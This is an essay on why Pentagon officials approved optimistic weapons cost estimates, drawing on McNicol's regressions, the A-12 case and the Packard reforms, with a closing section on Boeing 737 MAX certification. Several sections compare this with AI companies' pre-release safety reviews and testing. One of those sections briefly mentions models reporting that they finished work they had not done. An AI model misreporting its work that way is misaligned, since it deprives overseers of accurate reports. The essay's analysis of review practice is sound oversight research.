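Weapons programmes compete for money in the budget process, where each service has to fit its plans for the next five years under a ceiling. A new missile competes there with other weapons and, in effect, with everything else the service wants to pay for. Officials at the milestone review consider programmes one at a time, with no limit on the total cost of what they approve in a year. But the estimate from Milestone B becomes the basis of the missile's request for money, so the manager has a reason to keep it low before the review begins.

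Economists first described this incentive around 1980, but people who work on weapons buying seldom mention it. In 2014 a US Senate subcommittee collected the views of 31 experts on reforming the system. According to McNicol, only two named competition for funding as an important factor.

Suppose a manager's realistic estimate for a new aircraft is $10 billion, but superiors indicate that the service can find only $8.5 billion. The manager could propose a less capable aircraft, but about a year before Milestone B, changing its required capabilities involves a slow and cumbersome procedure. Changing the assumptions behind the estimate is much easier, and McNicol describes three ways of doing so.

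One way to produce a low estimate is to use optimistic costing methods. Workers get faster with practice, so analysts assume that the cost of building each aircraft falls as production goes on. If the cost falls by 10% every time total output doubles, the hundredth aircraft costs about half as much as the first. If it falls by 15%, the hundredth costs about a third as much. Both assumptions might sound reasonable, but they lead to very different totals. A manager can also count the same saving twice, once under a cost-cutting initiative and again under the ordinary improvement with practice.

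The manager can also lower the cost estimate through the acquisition plan. The plan can assume that the service will buy 60 aircraft a year when future budgets will probably cover 30, which makes production look more efficient than it will be. It can also allow too little testing or development time, or assume that too much software can be reused from an older aircraft.

The last way to lower an estimate is to misstate the technical features that analysts use to predict cost. A manager can understate an aircraft's weight or how much new software it will need, or overstate its reliability, which reduces the number of spare parts in the estimate.

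These changes don't make the aircraft cheaper. It gets heavier as engineers finish the design, the software takes longer to write, and the service buys fewer aircraft each year than planned. The $1.5 billion missing from the estimate then becomes cost growth.

McNicol's account of these routes comes from experience overseeing cost reviews at the Pentagon, not from a count of manipulated estimates. It is good evidence that managers could use them and that reviewers had trouble stopping them, but weaker evidence of how often managers did so on purpose. Someone whose job was to catch optimistic estimates might well overestimate how often the optimism was deliberate.

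### Choosing the least risky assumptions

Every unrealistic assumption carries some risk for the manager, because reviewers may notice it and delay the programme, or the later overrun may help get the programme cancelled. Nearly 20% of the programmes that passed Milestone B between 1965 and 2009 never reached production. McNicol's manager therefore starts with the assumptions that are safest to distort.

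In the aircraft example, the manager has to remove $1.5 billion. Suppose the manager can remove up to $1 billion by assuming faster learning in the factory, and up to another $1 billion by assuming a lower weight, without breaking the Pentagon's rules. Suppose also that each billion removed has a risk score of 2 if it comes from learning and 5 if it comes from weight. The least risky choice is to remove $1 billion through learning and $0.5 billion through weight, for a total risk of 2 + 2.5 = 4.5. Removing $1 billion through weight and $0.5 billion through learning would give 5 + 1 = 6. In this simple version of the model, the manager relies on the safer assumption as far as the rules allow before using the riskier one.

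The cost growth that follows is easy to calculate:

*cost growth from an unrealistic baseline = realistic cost ÷ approved cost − 1*

If the aircraft has a realistic cost of $10 billion and an approved cost of $8.5 billion, cost growth is about 18%. It would be 33% if money were tighter and the service could find only $7.5 billion, and 5% if the aircraft were one of the service's favourites and could get $9.5 billion. The model therefore predicts more cost growth when funding is tight and less when a programme has high priority. It also predicts less when the rules leave managers less room to adjust their assumptions.

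The prediction only requires managers to respond to pressure in the direction the model implies. McNicol doesn't claim that they solve this problem on paper, and few, if any, do. The prediction also requires reviewers to leave most proposed figures alone, which the limited records of past reviews suggest they did.

### Testing the prediction with a regression

Comparing averages can mislead if tight and loose periods differed in other ways, such as the rules in force. McNicol therefore ran a regression, a statistical method that estimates how strongly each of several factors is associated with an outcome while holding the others constant. It covers the same 156 programmes and gives this equation, in percentage points:

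*cost growth = 78.3 − 22.7 (if approved in a loose period) − 16.2 (if high priority) − an amount for the rules in force + 3.7 for each later loose year + 0.6 for each later tight year*

The starting figure of 78.3 is for a low-priority programme approved in a tight period under the 1965–69 rules. The Pentagon changed its rules several times after that, and each later set has its own amount to subtract from the starting figure. The amount for the 1970–82 rules is 58.5 points.

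In McNicol's regression, high-priority programmes had 16.2 points less cost growth than others, as McNicol's theory predicts. McNicol counted 33 programmes as high priority because they bought a weapon central to one of the service's main jobs, such as the F-22 fighter. The result is a useful test of the theory because some people had argued that high-priority programmes would have more cost growth. They thought a service might deliberately underestimate the cost of its most popular programmes, knowing that Congress would rescue them later, and use the spare money for less popular ones.

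For a low-priority programme approved in a tight year under the 1970–82 rules, an unrealistic baseline would account for cost growth of 78.3 − 58.5 = 19.8%. The figure would be 19.8 − 16.2 = 3.6% for a high-priority programme approved at the same time, and 19.8 − 22.7 = −2.9% for a low-priority programme approved in a loose year under the same rules. The negative figure means that the original estimate was slightly too high.

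These figures leave out what happened after approval. If the low-priority programme from the tight year lasted 13 years, the median in the data, and spent eight of them in tight periods and five in loose ones, the equation would add about 23 percentage points, bringing its total cost growth to about 43%.

The equation is less believable at the extremes. It predicts that a high-priority programme from a loose year would come in about 19% below its baseline, before any later growth. The effects of priority and loose funding probably don't simply add up. The 19.8% is also approximate, because it treats the whole starting figure of 78.3 as error in the original baselines. McNicol calls this assumption reasonable but not entirely accurate.

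The estimates for funding and priority each have a p-value of 0.07, which means that if the factor made no difference, chance would still produce an estimate at least that far from zero about 7% of the time. Many researchers want this figure to be 5% or lower, so neither result is conclusive on its own. The equation has an R-squared of 0.25, so it accounts for about a quarter of the variation in cost growth between programmes. That is respectable for such crude measures, but too little for predicting the cost of a particular aircraft.

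The funding effect persists when the equation changes. McNicol tried four versions in the April 2018 paper, all without the priority factor, and found more cost growth after tight-period approvals in every one. In the three versions that measure the effect of a loose-period approval directly, it reduced cost growth by 27 to 40 points, with p-values below 0.03. However, those three versions leave out three programmes from the 1980s that had very large overruns despite winning approval in a loose period. McNicol excluded them because their contracts were unusual, but the exclusion strengthens the result.

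A more serious weakness is that funding changed only three times among these approvals. The regression treats the data as 156 separate pieces of evidence, but for estimating the effect of funding, they are closer to four large groups. Anything else that rose and fell with the budget could produce the same result. McNicol replies that such a factor would have to track the budget through two complete cycles, and that no obvious candidate does.

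Average cost growth was 37% in the second tight period, even though inflation was fairly low for most of it, so imperfect adjustment for the rapid price rises of the 1970s may not fully explain the cost growth.

### Programmes that grew when money returned

In the regression, programmes added 3.7 points of cost growth for each year of loose budgets after approval, but only 0.6 points for each tight year, which is too small to distinguish from zero. This is hard to explain if the original estimates were the problem, because costs would then be expected to rise in tight years too.

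In the 2018 report, McNicol examined this by splitting the programmes approved when funding was tight into two groups, leaving out those approved in 1965–69 and 1994–2000. Costs grew by an average of 15% in programmes that finished before funding became plentiful again, and by 45% in those that continued past that point. Reviewers could not have told the two groups apart at Milestone B, so there is little reason to think one group started with much more optimistic estimates.

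Programme length explains part of the difference. In *Post-Milestone B Funding Climate and Cost Growth in Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2017), McNicol found that the programmes that finished early had lasted about seven years on average, and the others about fifteen. But for programmes begun when funding was tight, each year of loose funding still added about 5% to the cost, compared with 1.6% for each year of tight funding.

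The Global Broadcast System, a satellite programme that sends data to military units, illustrates what may have happened. It passed Milestone B when budgets were tight. In December 2002 the Pentagon ordered it to switch to internet-based technology, and money for the Iraq war helped pay for new equipment. The cost rose because the Pentagon bought a better system than it had originally approved.

SBIRS-High, an infrared satellite system, also passed Milestone B in a tight period, but with an unrealistic cost estimate. About a third of the growth in the cost of buying each satellite came before 2003, and most of the rest came between 2003 and 2009, when money was easier to find. McNicol describes such programmes as using a loose period to "get well", and in this case the Pentagon paid more for what SBIRS-High had originally promised.

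Only SBIRS-High fits the theory that competition leads to unrealistic baselines. The 2017 paper could not separate the two kinds of growth statistically, and McNicol concluded that doing so would require examining the programmes individually.

Low cost growth in the programmes that finished early doesn't prove that their baselines were realistic, either. A manager who runs short of money in a tight year may have to deliver a weapon that does less than promised. The optimism then results in poor performance, which these data don't measure.

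### How much growth came from the original estimate

A Pentagon office tried to separate cost growth due to added capability from cost growth due to mistakes, in a database it built over nearly 20 years. For programmes approved when money was tight, the office attributed 12 percentage points of average cost growth to added capability and 22 to mistakes. For programmes approved in 1981–86, when money was plentiful, it attributed 11 points to added capability and 4 to mistakes.

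These figures support McNicol's theory more than they might seem to. Added capability caused about a third of cost growth in the tight-period programmes, but it caused nearly as much growth in the loose-period ones. It therefore explains very little of the gap between them, which came almost entirely from mistakes. The evidence is better for the first funding cycle than for the second, because the figures stop at the end of 2002, just as money was becoming plentiful again, and omit any upgrades the Pentagon added later. Separating upgrades from mistakes also takes judgement, particularly when the original requirements were vague.

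"Mistakes" in this database include both unrealistic baselines and bad management after approval. McNicol estimates from the Pentagon's data that management errors caused about 10% of cost growth in tight periods and programme changes a little over a third. That leaves about 55% for unrealistic baselines. The regression gives a much lower share, about 12 points out of 37, or just under a third.

McNicol finds no good reason to trust one set of figures over the other. If the regression is right, unrealistic baselines were not the main cause of cost growth, although McNicol's summary calls them the largest cause. Even so, a bias of 12 points is substantial. A programme with a realistic cost of $10 billion would, on average, have won approval at about $8.9 billion.

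Some baselines were unrealistic because Congress or senior officials had ordered an impossible schedule or an unsuitable contract, rather than because of competition for funding. McNicol reports that such orders from senior defence officials were at least a significant cause in 14 of 55 programmes whose costs grew by half or more.

### Contracts, culture and technical trouble

Unsuitable contracts could plausibly also explain the whole pattern. In the 1960s the Pentagon often made a company commit to a price for both development and production before anyone knew how difficult the development would be. These contracts nearly always led to large overruns, and they were common in 1965–69, when average cost growth was 74%. They therefore inflate the average for the first tight period. Without those years, that average falls from 46% to 37%, still twice the 18% for the loose period that followed.

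In the 1980s, by contrast, the bad contracts narrowed the gap in average cost growth between tight and loose periods. Three programmes approved in the loose period used similar terms: the C-17 transport aircraft, the T-45 training jet and the JSTARS surveillance aircraft. Their costs grew by 57%, 70% and 123% respectively. Without them, average cost growth for programmes approved in 1983–86 falls from 20% to 12%.

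McNicol is sceptical of the common view that the culture of the organisations that buy weapons is to blame for overruns, because the same organisations produced large overruns in some years and small ones in others. A culture of optimism may well exist, but to explain this pattern it would have to become much weaker whenever the budget grew. A simpler explanation is that people responded to the amount of money available.

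Most earlier studies looked for causes of cost growth within the programmes. *Cost Overruns and Their Precursors* (Dirksen 2014) lists the causes that researchers had proposed, including unexpected technical difficulties, changing requirements, estimating errors, labour shortages, and starting production before development is finished. McNicol doesn't dispute these. According to the McNicol slides, the funding climate makes features such as too little testing more likely to end up in the baseline, but does not itself cause cost growth.

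In *A Reduced Form Model of Cost Growth*, McNicol shows mathematically that the two kinds of explanation are compatible. Suppose a manager who is short of money plans too few tests, and a fault that testing would have caught leads to an expensive redesign. An engineer who investigates will correctly blame the lack of testing. But if the Pentagon responds only by requiring more tests, the next manager who is short of money can lower the cost estimate by assuming the weapon will weigh less.

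### From cost to safety

McNicol's data measure cost, not safety, and cover only programmes approved by 2009. The cut-off leaves time for costs to emerge, but it excludes the present system. Under a law passed in 2015, the services now make most Milestone B decisions, which officials above them used to make.

Cost is also much easier to check than safety. The Pentagon eventually has to pay for its aircraft, so if an estimate was 30% too low, the error becomes visible even if every reviewer accepted it. An AI company that overstates how well its safeguards work may never find out, either because no attacker tries the right method or because nobody traces the harm back to the model.

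The consequences of being wrong also differ. A Pentagon manager could reasonably hope that a larger budget would arrive in time to cover the shortfall, and for many programmes it did. But more money can't undo a cyberattack that a model has already helped carry out. That ought to make AI teams more careful than weapons managers, provided they expect someone to connect the attack with the claim they made before launch.

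## Why Pentagon officials approved estimates they had reason to doubt

Competition for money explains why a manager would submit a low estimate, but not why officials approved it after a milestone review of about six months, when they had a mandate to insist on realistic figures. McNicol finds that 36 of the 110 programmes approved in tight funding periods overran by more than 50%, and another 20 by 30% to 50%.

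Later upgrades caused some of this growth, but McNicol also describes officials accepting baselines despite credible evidence that they were unrealistic.

### What happened when the estimates differed

The Pentagon's main defence against optimistic figures was an independent estimate, which analysts in the defence secretary's office prepared separately from the service that wanted the weapon. In 2005 McNicol led a study of what officials did with these estimates. It covered 63 programmes approved between 1985 and 1998. For 25 of them, the researchers found the service's estimate, the independent estimate and a record of the decision.

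Cost came up in only eight of the 25 reviews. In five of those, the approver accepted the service's estimate. In a sixth, the approver ordered changes to the programme but still funded it on the service's figures. In the other two, the approver relied on the independent estimate, fully in one and partly in the other. Officials therefore changed the programme or its cost estimate in at most three of the 25 reviews.

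McNicol thinks even this exaggerates how often they intervened, because documents would almost certainly have survived if anyone had raised the issue of cost in the other 38 reviews. On that assumption, officials made changes in three of 63 cases, or about 5%, though the argument depends on how well the Pentagon kept its files.

A low rate of intervention does not by itself prove that the review was weak. In the 17 reviews where cost did not come up, the two estimates may have been close. A service that expects a second estimate may also make its own more realistic beforehand, which would not appear in the study as a change. The eight disputed cases are harder to explain this way, because the service's figures prevailed in six of them.

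Officials stopped refusing programmes outright after the early 1990s. A manager with an unrealistic plan was more likely to face a delay or a demand for changes, which could still hurt the programme when it competed for funding.

### Why the service's figure usually won

Suppose a service estimates that a new aircraft will cost $8.5 billion, and independent analysts put it at $10 billion. The gap might come from four or five assumptions. The service's engineers know more about the aircraft than the analysts do and will have an answer on each point. McNicol writes that such disputes usually involve several obscure technical issues and some judgement, so the two sides can seldom settle them conclusively.

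In practice, this favours the service. An approver who wants proof before overruling an estimate will almost never overrule one, because the proof comes years later, when the actual costs are known.

Officials considered programmes one at a time, so they could also judge each of ten programmes affordable when the Pentagon could not afford all ten. In the mid-1990s the Pentagon added a separate affordability check, but its limits applied only within a type of weapon, such as tactical aircraft, and McNicol reports that it was widely considered ineffective.

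By then, separate organisations also ran the milestone reviews, the stages of the budget process and the decisions about what weapons should be able to do. An approver who thought an estimate was $1.5 billion too low could not find the missing money or remove a requirement without coordinating with other offices, whereas approving the programme required only a signature.

McNicol (2018) adds in *Have Changes in Acquisition Policy Influenced Cost Growth* that reviewers may have been overworked. When money was tight, fewer programmes reached Milestone B each year, but each may have had more problems, and some of those problems may never have reached the approver. The services also fought harder against any change that would delay a programme or make it look more expensive. McNicol thinks explanations like these are right for some programmes, but none accounts for the whole pattern.

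Some officials, particularly in the services, didn't think that overruns did much harm. People at the Pentagon often compare a low estimate to signing a contract for a Cadillac but budgeting for a Chevrolet. On this view, the Cadillac costs the same whether the service admits its price at the start or halfway through, so a low estimate only postpones part of the bill. Most programmes with unrealistic baselines do survive in roughly their original form.

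### Whether approval could be reasonable

Pentagon officials had no attractive alternative when budgets were tight. A service that could not afford everything it wanted could buy several advanced weapons slowly, buy fewer advanced weapons at an efficient rate, or buy a larger number of simpler weapons.

The services often preferred to develop several advanced weapons and buy them slowly, which kept more programmes going. Buying fewer types of advanced weapon looks like the best value, because factories working at an efficient rate produce each unit more cheaply, but it would also leave the country with fewer defence factories. Buying simpler weapons would mean less advanced development work.

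A manager who openly proposed buying fewer units each year would have had to submit a higher cost per unit. An unrealistic estimate led to much the same result, because the service bought fewer units each year to stay within its budget once the true cost emerged, usually late in development or early in production. McNicol concludes that, for selected programmes when budgets were tight, someone could reasonably argue that accepting an unrealistic baseline was the best option.

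This is a good defence of the officials' judgement but a weaker one of the review. If an approver had written that the aircraft would probably cost $10 billion and that the service would have to buy it slowly, Congress could have debated that choice. Instead, the approved baseline showed $8.5 billion. McNicol suggests that some approvers may have knowingly accepted more risk, with at least tacit support from the defence secretary. If so, those approvers understood the risk, but anyone who relied on the published baseline was misled.

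The claim that overruns do no harm is also wrong, though the direct cost is smaller than the headline figures suggest. When a programme needs more money than planned, the Pentagon usually takes it from other weapons by buying them more slowly, which makes each one more expensive. The only published estimate, from an earlier study by McNicol, puts this extra cost at 2% to 8% of Pentagon spending on developing and buying all its major weapons. The estimate covers overruns from every cause except deliberate changes to a programme.

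With realistic estimates, the Pentagon would run fewer programmes at once, but it would finish them sooner and could buy 2% to 8% more over the long run. McNicol notes that later research suggests the upper figure could be higher.

The 2% to 8% figure leaves out a harm that may be more serious. A programme that makes reasonable technical progress tends to get its missing money eventually, whether or not it is the best use of that money. Programmes with the least honest estimates can therefore move ahead of better ones. McNicol argues that this shifts control over spending from the president, the defence secretary and Congress to the service organisations that buy the weapons.

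### The warning about the A-12

The A-12 was a stealth bomber that the Navy planned to fly from aircraft carriers. Officials set aside a warning about it in the middle of development, not at Milestone B, but the case is unusually well documented. Abba (2026), who worked in the Pentagon office that gave the warning, describes the case in *The A-12 Cost Overrun*. The account draws on a Navy inquiry led by the lawyer Chester Paul Beach, which the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991) also summarises.

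The Pentagon approved full development in January 1988. McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics agreed to do the work for no more than $4.777 billion and to pay anything above that themselves. The programme was so secret that Abba's office, which routinely checked the costs of large contracts, had no access to its figures.

The Pentagon comptroller's staff gave the first warning in August 1989, when they described overruns and delays in a draft budget paper. That December the defence secretary ordered a review of four aircraft programmes, including the A-12. The review's working group did not focus on the comptroller's figures. In January the Navy's programme manager assured the group that the work would stay below the ceiling, and the group put off further questions about cost until a visit to the companies in March.

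Abba's office finally got access on March 26, 1990. An analyst looked at the figures that day and reported that the contract was a disaster. Gary Christle, who ran the office, checked the analysis and agreed. The companies would exceed the ceiling by at least $1 billion, and they were at least a year behind.

The companies' own reports should have raised suspicion. By April they had finished 37% of the work and had overrun its budget by $459 million, but they forecast a final overrun of only $354 million. They were in effect promising to save $105 million on the remaining work. If the rest had overrun at the same rate, the total overrun would have been about $1.2 billion. Christensen reports in *SCI based EAC Upper Bound to Final Cost* that Beach pointed out that on hundreds of completed programmes, a projection from cost performance to date had been a reasonable lower limit for the final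 cost. The companies and the Navy's programme office had both forecast a final cost below that limit.

Christle briefed the Navy's programme manager and other officials, who found the presentation "compelling" but noted that Christle had only just seen the data and knew little about the programme. On April 4 the warning reached John Betti, the under secretary in charge of weapons buying. Betti wanted to immediately call the heads of both companies, but advisers including Christle recommended waiting because the Pentagon was negotiating changes to the contract. The next day another official mentioned the $1 billion figure to the defence secretary, but they did not discuss it in detail.

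Betti made the calls on April 13. General Dynamics admitted to a possible overrun of $100 million to $300 million, which it said the companies could absorb. McDonnell Douglas expected no overrun. Four days later Betti told the secretary that the A-12 had some cost risk and a tight schedule, but identified no specific problem. On April 26 the secretary announced that the programme would continue, with fewer aircraft.

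On May 31 the Navy ordered the first six production aircraft for $1.198 billion. The next day the companies told the Navy that the first flight would be late, that the aircraft would not meet some of its specifications, and that they could not absorb the overrun. The Navy ended the contract in January 1991.

The reasons for discounting Christle's estimate sounded sensible, since it was new and disagreed with the figures from everyone who had worked on the aircraft. Betti later called Christle "very knowledgeable" but "a new kid on the block" on the A-12. But Christle was new only because secrecy had kept Christle's office out for two years, and the people whose figures seemed more reliable all wanted the programme to continue.

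Beach found that the companies' cost-tracking systems were excellent and that analysts had interpreted the data correctly, but managers had not relied on them. One admiral had held back bad news so that it would not distract a senior Navy official from approving the next stage.

The investigators disagreed about Betti's conduct. Beach's team considered it appropriate, but Betti had appointed three of the team's members, including Christle. The Department of Defense Inspector General accepted the team's account of events but found that Betti had not been sceptical enough and should have made the Navy and the companies show what was wrong with the $1 billion estimate. This criticism seems fair, because Betti asked the companies whether they agreed with the warning, which they could answer with a reassurance. Asking them to find the error would have forced them to deal with the numbers.

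Betti resigned in December 1990. This dismayed Abba, who thought Betti had done more than any predecessor to make officials take cost seriously. Abba had worked for Christle and admired Betti, so this view is hardly neutral. But if it is true, it is worrying that an approver who cared about realistic estimates, and had a correct one within days, still forwarded the optimistic one.

Abba's account also gives a reason to doubt that reviewers should be as independent as possible. Until September 1989 the office reported to the comptroller, which kept it independent of the people buying weapons but also made it easier for them to ignore. Its staff feared losing their independence when it moved into the weapons-buying organisation, but senior officials then began asking for its figures at monthly meetings. The A-12 warning reached Betti quickly because of the move, although it did not persuade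 him.

### What reduced the worst overruns

The reforms with the best evidence behind them are among the oldest. In July 1969 David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, changed a review process that the Pentagon had set up only five years earlier. He banned contracts that fixed a price for development and production together. He also added a phase in which engineers had to show that the critical technologies worked before full development could begin. Packard called this "fly before you buy" and encouraged prototypes but did not require them. Companies had to finish development before getting approval for full production, and a new council of senior officials made the reviews more thorough.

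Average cost growth fell from 74% for programmes approved in 1965–69 to 37% for those approved in 1970–80. Funding was tight in both periods, so looser budgets cannot explain the improvement.

Most of the improvement came from having fewer programmes with very large cost growth. *Further Evidence on the Effect of Acquisition Policy and Process* (McNicol, Tate and colleagues, 2016) counted the programmes whose production cost per unit grew by at least 143%. The table covers programmes approved in tight periods, including some that were unfinished, and leaves out development costs.

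| Year of approval | Review process | Programmes | Average growth | Growth of at least 143% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964–69 | Before Packard | 16 | 90% | 3 |
| 1970–80 | Packard's reforms | 49 | 36% | 0 |
| 1987–89 | Packard's system, revised | 10 | 42% | 1 |
| 1990–93 | New senior review board | 11 | 35% | 0 |
| 1994–2000 | Oversight relaxed | 27 | 78% | 7 |
| 2001–02 | Oversight tightened again | 6 | 113% | 1 |

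Only one of the 70 programmes approved between 1970 and 1993 had an extreme overrun, compared with three of the 16 approved before the Packard reforms. Excluding the extreme cases, average cost growth was 47% before the reforms and 36% in the decade after them, which was not a statistically significant difference. Reviewers apparently became much better at stopping plans headed for extreme overruns, but not much better at correcting ordinary optimism in estimates.

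The ban on combined contracts probably accounts for a substantial part of this. McNicol identifies ten programmes that used them, including some approved after the ban. Their costs grew by 86% on average, and only one programme's costs grew by less than 50%. The new technology phase presumably also helped by exposing some problems before anyone approved a baseline. McNicol and colleagues also suggest that knowing they would face a serious review may have discouraged the services from proposing the riskiest plans.

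Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, reported in 1993 that the improvement after Packard's reforms disappeared once they accounted for how long programmes lasted. This is a reasonable objection, because costs have more time to grow in a longer programme. But in McNicol's later data, the programmes approved in 1970–80 lasted longer than the earlier ones, at about 15 years compared with 13, and were much more likely to continue into a period of plentiful money, when costs tend to rise. Both differences should have made Packard's record look worse, so McNicol's evidence is stronger, although it relies on only 16 programmes from before the reforms.

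The Pentagon changed its rules dozens of times over the next four decades, and McNicol finds no statistically significant difference in cost growth between the later sets of rules. But a separate test found that cost growth fell by about 0.4 percentage points a year, which would add up to 16 points over 40 years. McNicol concludes only that, for a given funding climate, cost growth did not rise after 1970 and may have fallen modestly.

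Seven of the 27 programmes approved in 1994–2000, when oversight was weaker, had extreme overruns, which suggests that loosening a review can do more harm than refining it does good. McNicol later offered a narrower explanation based on a new type of contract, used mainly for satellites, that made companies responsible for delivering a working system with little government supervision. Managers expected savings and built them into the baselines, in at least some cases over the objections of independent analysts. The savings never came, and costs rose sharply in five of the six programmes that McNicol lists. The Pentagon cancelled the sixth. The same reforms brought both the contracts and the weaker oversight, so it is hard to say which did more damage.

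### The rules since 2009

A 2009 law put a new director in charge of independent cost estimates and raised the penalty for large overruns. If a programme's unit cost rises 50% above its original baseline, the Pentagon has 60 days to end the programme or certify to Congress that it is essential to national security. If the programme continues, the Pentagon must also explain the root cause of the overrun.

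Large overruns have become less common. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025), the Pentagon reported an average of 2.4 serious cost breaches a year over the decade from 2012. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, counted about 5.7 a year over the 13 years from 1997. The decline is encouraging, particularly because McNicol dates the start of another tight funding period to 2011. But the full costs of programmes approved in that period may take more than a decade to emerge. Programmes on some of the Pentagon's newer, faster acquisition routes may also be exempt from reporting breaches, so they could overrun without adding to the count.

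Congress has learned less from the required explanations than it might have hoped. McNicol looked at 14 root-cause studies published in the five years after the law and found that most identified only an immediate cause, such as an unrealistic schedule. Few could establish why a senior official had approved the schedule.

Since 2018 the services have approved most of their own programmes at Milestone B. McNicol suspects this will not last, because the services and the defence secretary's office usually want different things, and the change removes a check on the side that wants the weapon. It is too early to judge the change by final costs. The new routes were meant to deliver weapons faster, but Defense Acquisition Magazine reported in 2025 that they may not be significantly faster than the old one. It also still described a "conspiracy of optimism" in weapons buying.

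### How far the comparison with AI goes

Reviewers at AI companies also have disputes they cannot settle before launch. Suppose a model does badly on a test of hacking ability. The product team concludes that it cannot hack, while a tester suspects that nobody gave it the right tools. If the approver expects the tester to prove the danger, the product team will usually win, just as the services usually did. A company can instead make the product team show that the tester is wrong, as the Inspector General thought Betti should have done with the Navy.

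Pentagon officials approved estimates one at a time without an overall view, and reviewing AI releases one at a time creates a similar problem. Each launch may add a risk that seems small enough to accept, while nobody decides how much risk the company should take in a year. Anthropic's Risk Reports come closer to an overall view because they cover several models together.

Companies that invite outsiders to test their models can also learn from the A-12. If the testers get access a week before launch and find something alarming, an executive can truthfully say that the testers don't know the model well. Giving them access earlier would remove that excuse.

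Packard's technology phase resembles OpenAI's proposal for safety documents before major training runs, and the practice of letting a few staff use a model before customers do. In all three, people find problems before the organisation has committed itself. Such reforms seem to have prevented disasters at the Pentagon but left everyday optimism mostly intact. That would be a good result for AI, because a few extreme failures could do most of the harm.

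In other ways an AI company is in a worse position. Its reviewers may have days to reach a decision that the Pentagon's approvers had months to make. The approvers in McNicol's data also worked above the military services and did not run the programmes they judged. OpenAI's chief executive approves releases and also answers for the company's revenue. This is closer to the Pentagon's arrangement since 2018, in which each service approves most of its own weapons. No AI executive can cancel a rival's model, but the Pentagon's leaders could reduce the competition for money by cancelling some programmes.

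AI companies do have one advantage in that they can withdraw a product quickly. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within days of its launch, while the Navy took seven months to end the A-12 contract after the contractors admitted they could not meet it. But a company cannot recall a model after publishing its weights.

The most important difference is still that the Pentagon eventually learns what a weapon cost, while an AI company may never learn whether its risk estimate was right. Twenty releases would probably pass without a catastrophe whether the risk from each was 1% or 0.1%, so the lack of one would do little to show which estimate was correct.

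Companies can check narrower claims. Before a launch, they could record how many hours they expect a skilled attacker to need to get past a safeguard, or how often they expect the model to report finishing work it has not done. Six months later, they could compare those forecasts with what happened. If the results were usually worse than the forecasts, and the gap was larger when a rival had just launched a model, they would have the same kind of evidence about their own reviews that McNicol found about the Pentagon's.

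## Review under commercial pressure in aircraft and drug approval

Reviewers might take more care over a safety claim than over a cost estimate, because a mistake about safety can kill people. Aircraft and drugs offer a way to check this, because in both industries someone must approve a product's safety before it goes on sale, and researchers or investigators have later examined what the approvers missed.

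The two cases also help to separate rivalry from deadlines, which usually occur together in an AI launch. Many of the people who certified Boeing's 737 MAX worked for Boeing, which would profit from the plane. Reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gain nothing from a drug's sales but are expected to decide by a deadline.

### How Boeing employees certified Boeing's aircraft

Airlines cannot fly passengers on a new aircraft model until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, has certified its design. The FAA has too few engineers to check everything, so for more than 50 years it has let manufacturers' employees do some of the work. Under the present system, which dates from 2005, a manufacturer sets up a unit of its own staff to decide whether designs meet the FAA's rules. During the development of Boeing's 737 MAX, these employees were called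 authorised representatives. Boeing paid them, but they were supposed to act for the FAA.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the fullest account of how the FAA delegated certification work to Boeing. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote it after an 18-month investigation. The FAA meant to delegate well-understood, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical to safety for itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before certification, it had delegated 79 of 91.

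Regulators have good reasons to delegate review to manufacturers, whose engineers know the aircraft better than any official could. Regulators in other countries also delegate. US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, so the system was not obviously failing.

Its weakness was that a representative with doubts could raise them inside Boeing without telling the FAA. The committee found four instances on the MAX in which representatives failed to represent the FAA's interests, but acknowledged that not all four broke the rules. The FAA had already seen signs of this problem, and in a settlement that took effect in January 2016, it required the two most senior people in Boeing's unit to stop advocating for the company.

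### The claim that pilots would react within seconds

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher on the wings. This changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It relied on one of the two sensors that measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down when there was no need to.

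Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise this as a runaway stabiliser, a familiar fault in which the motor keeps moving the stabiliser in one direction. The remedy is to cut the motor's power with two switches. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would respond within four seconds.

In November 2012 Boeing had evidence that this was too optimistic. Two of its test pilots had tried a similar failure in a simulator. One, with a colleague's help, reacted in about four seconds, but the other took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic", a term the FAA uses for failures likely to kill several people or destroy the aircraft.

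An engineer emailed the pilots to ask whether Boeing could assume that trained pilots would react quickly enough, and classify the failure as "hazardous", or should assume that some would not, and classify it as catastrophic. Boeing kept the assumption that they would react in time. US rules do not allow any single failure to have a catastrophic result, so the catastrophic classification would probably have ruled out a design that relied on one sensor.

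One pilot's slow reaction in a simulator didn't prove that most pilots would be slow, so the obvious response was to test more pilots, preferably ordinary airline pilots facing the alarms that a failed sensor would set off. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents, found that neither Boeing's safety assessment nor its simulator tests had covered the combined effect of those alarms.

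The assumption then survived several more chances to catch it:

- **June 2013.** Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. An authorised representative concurred.
- **December 2015.** A representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing left the design as it was.
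- **March 2016.** Two senior managers approved a change that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speed. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed. Hours after the approval, it asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the change.
- **June 2016.** After a test flight in which MCAS worked against the pilot, engineers asked about faulty sensors and repeated activation. One colleague replied that it was probably not a safety issue. A meeting a week later concluded that no redesign was needed, partly because other systems would also react to the fault.

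The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. In October 2018 a sensor failed on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019 after a similar failure. The two accidents killed all 346 people on board.

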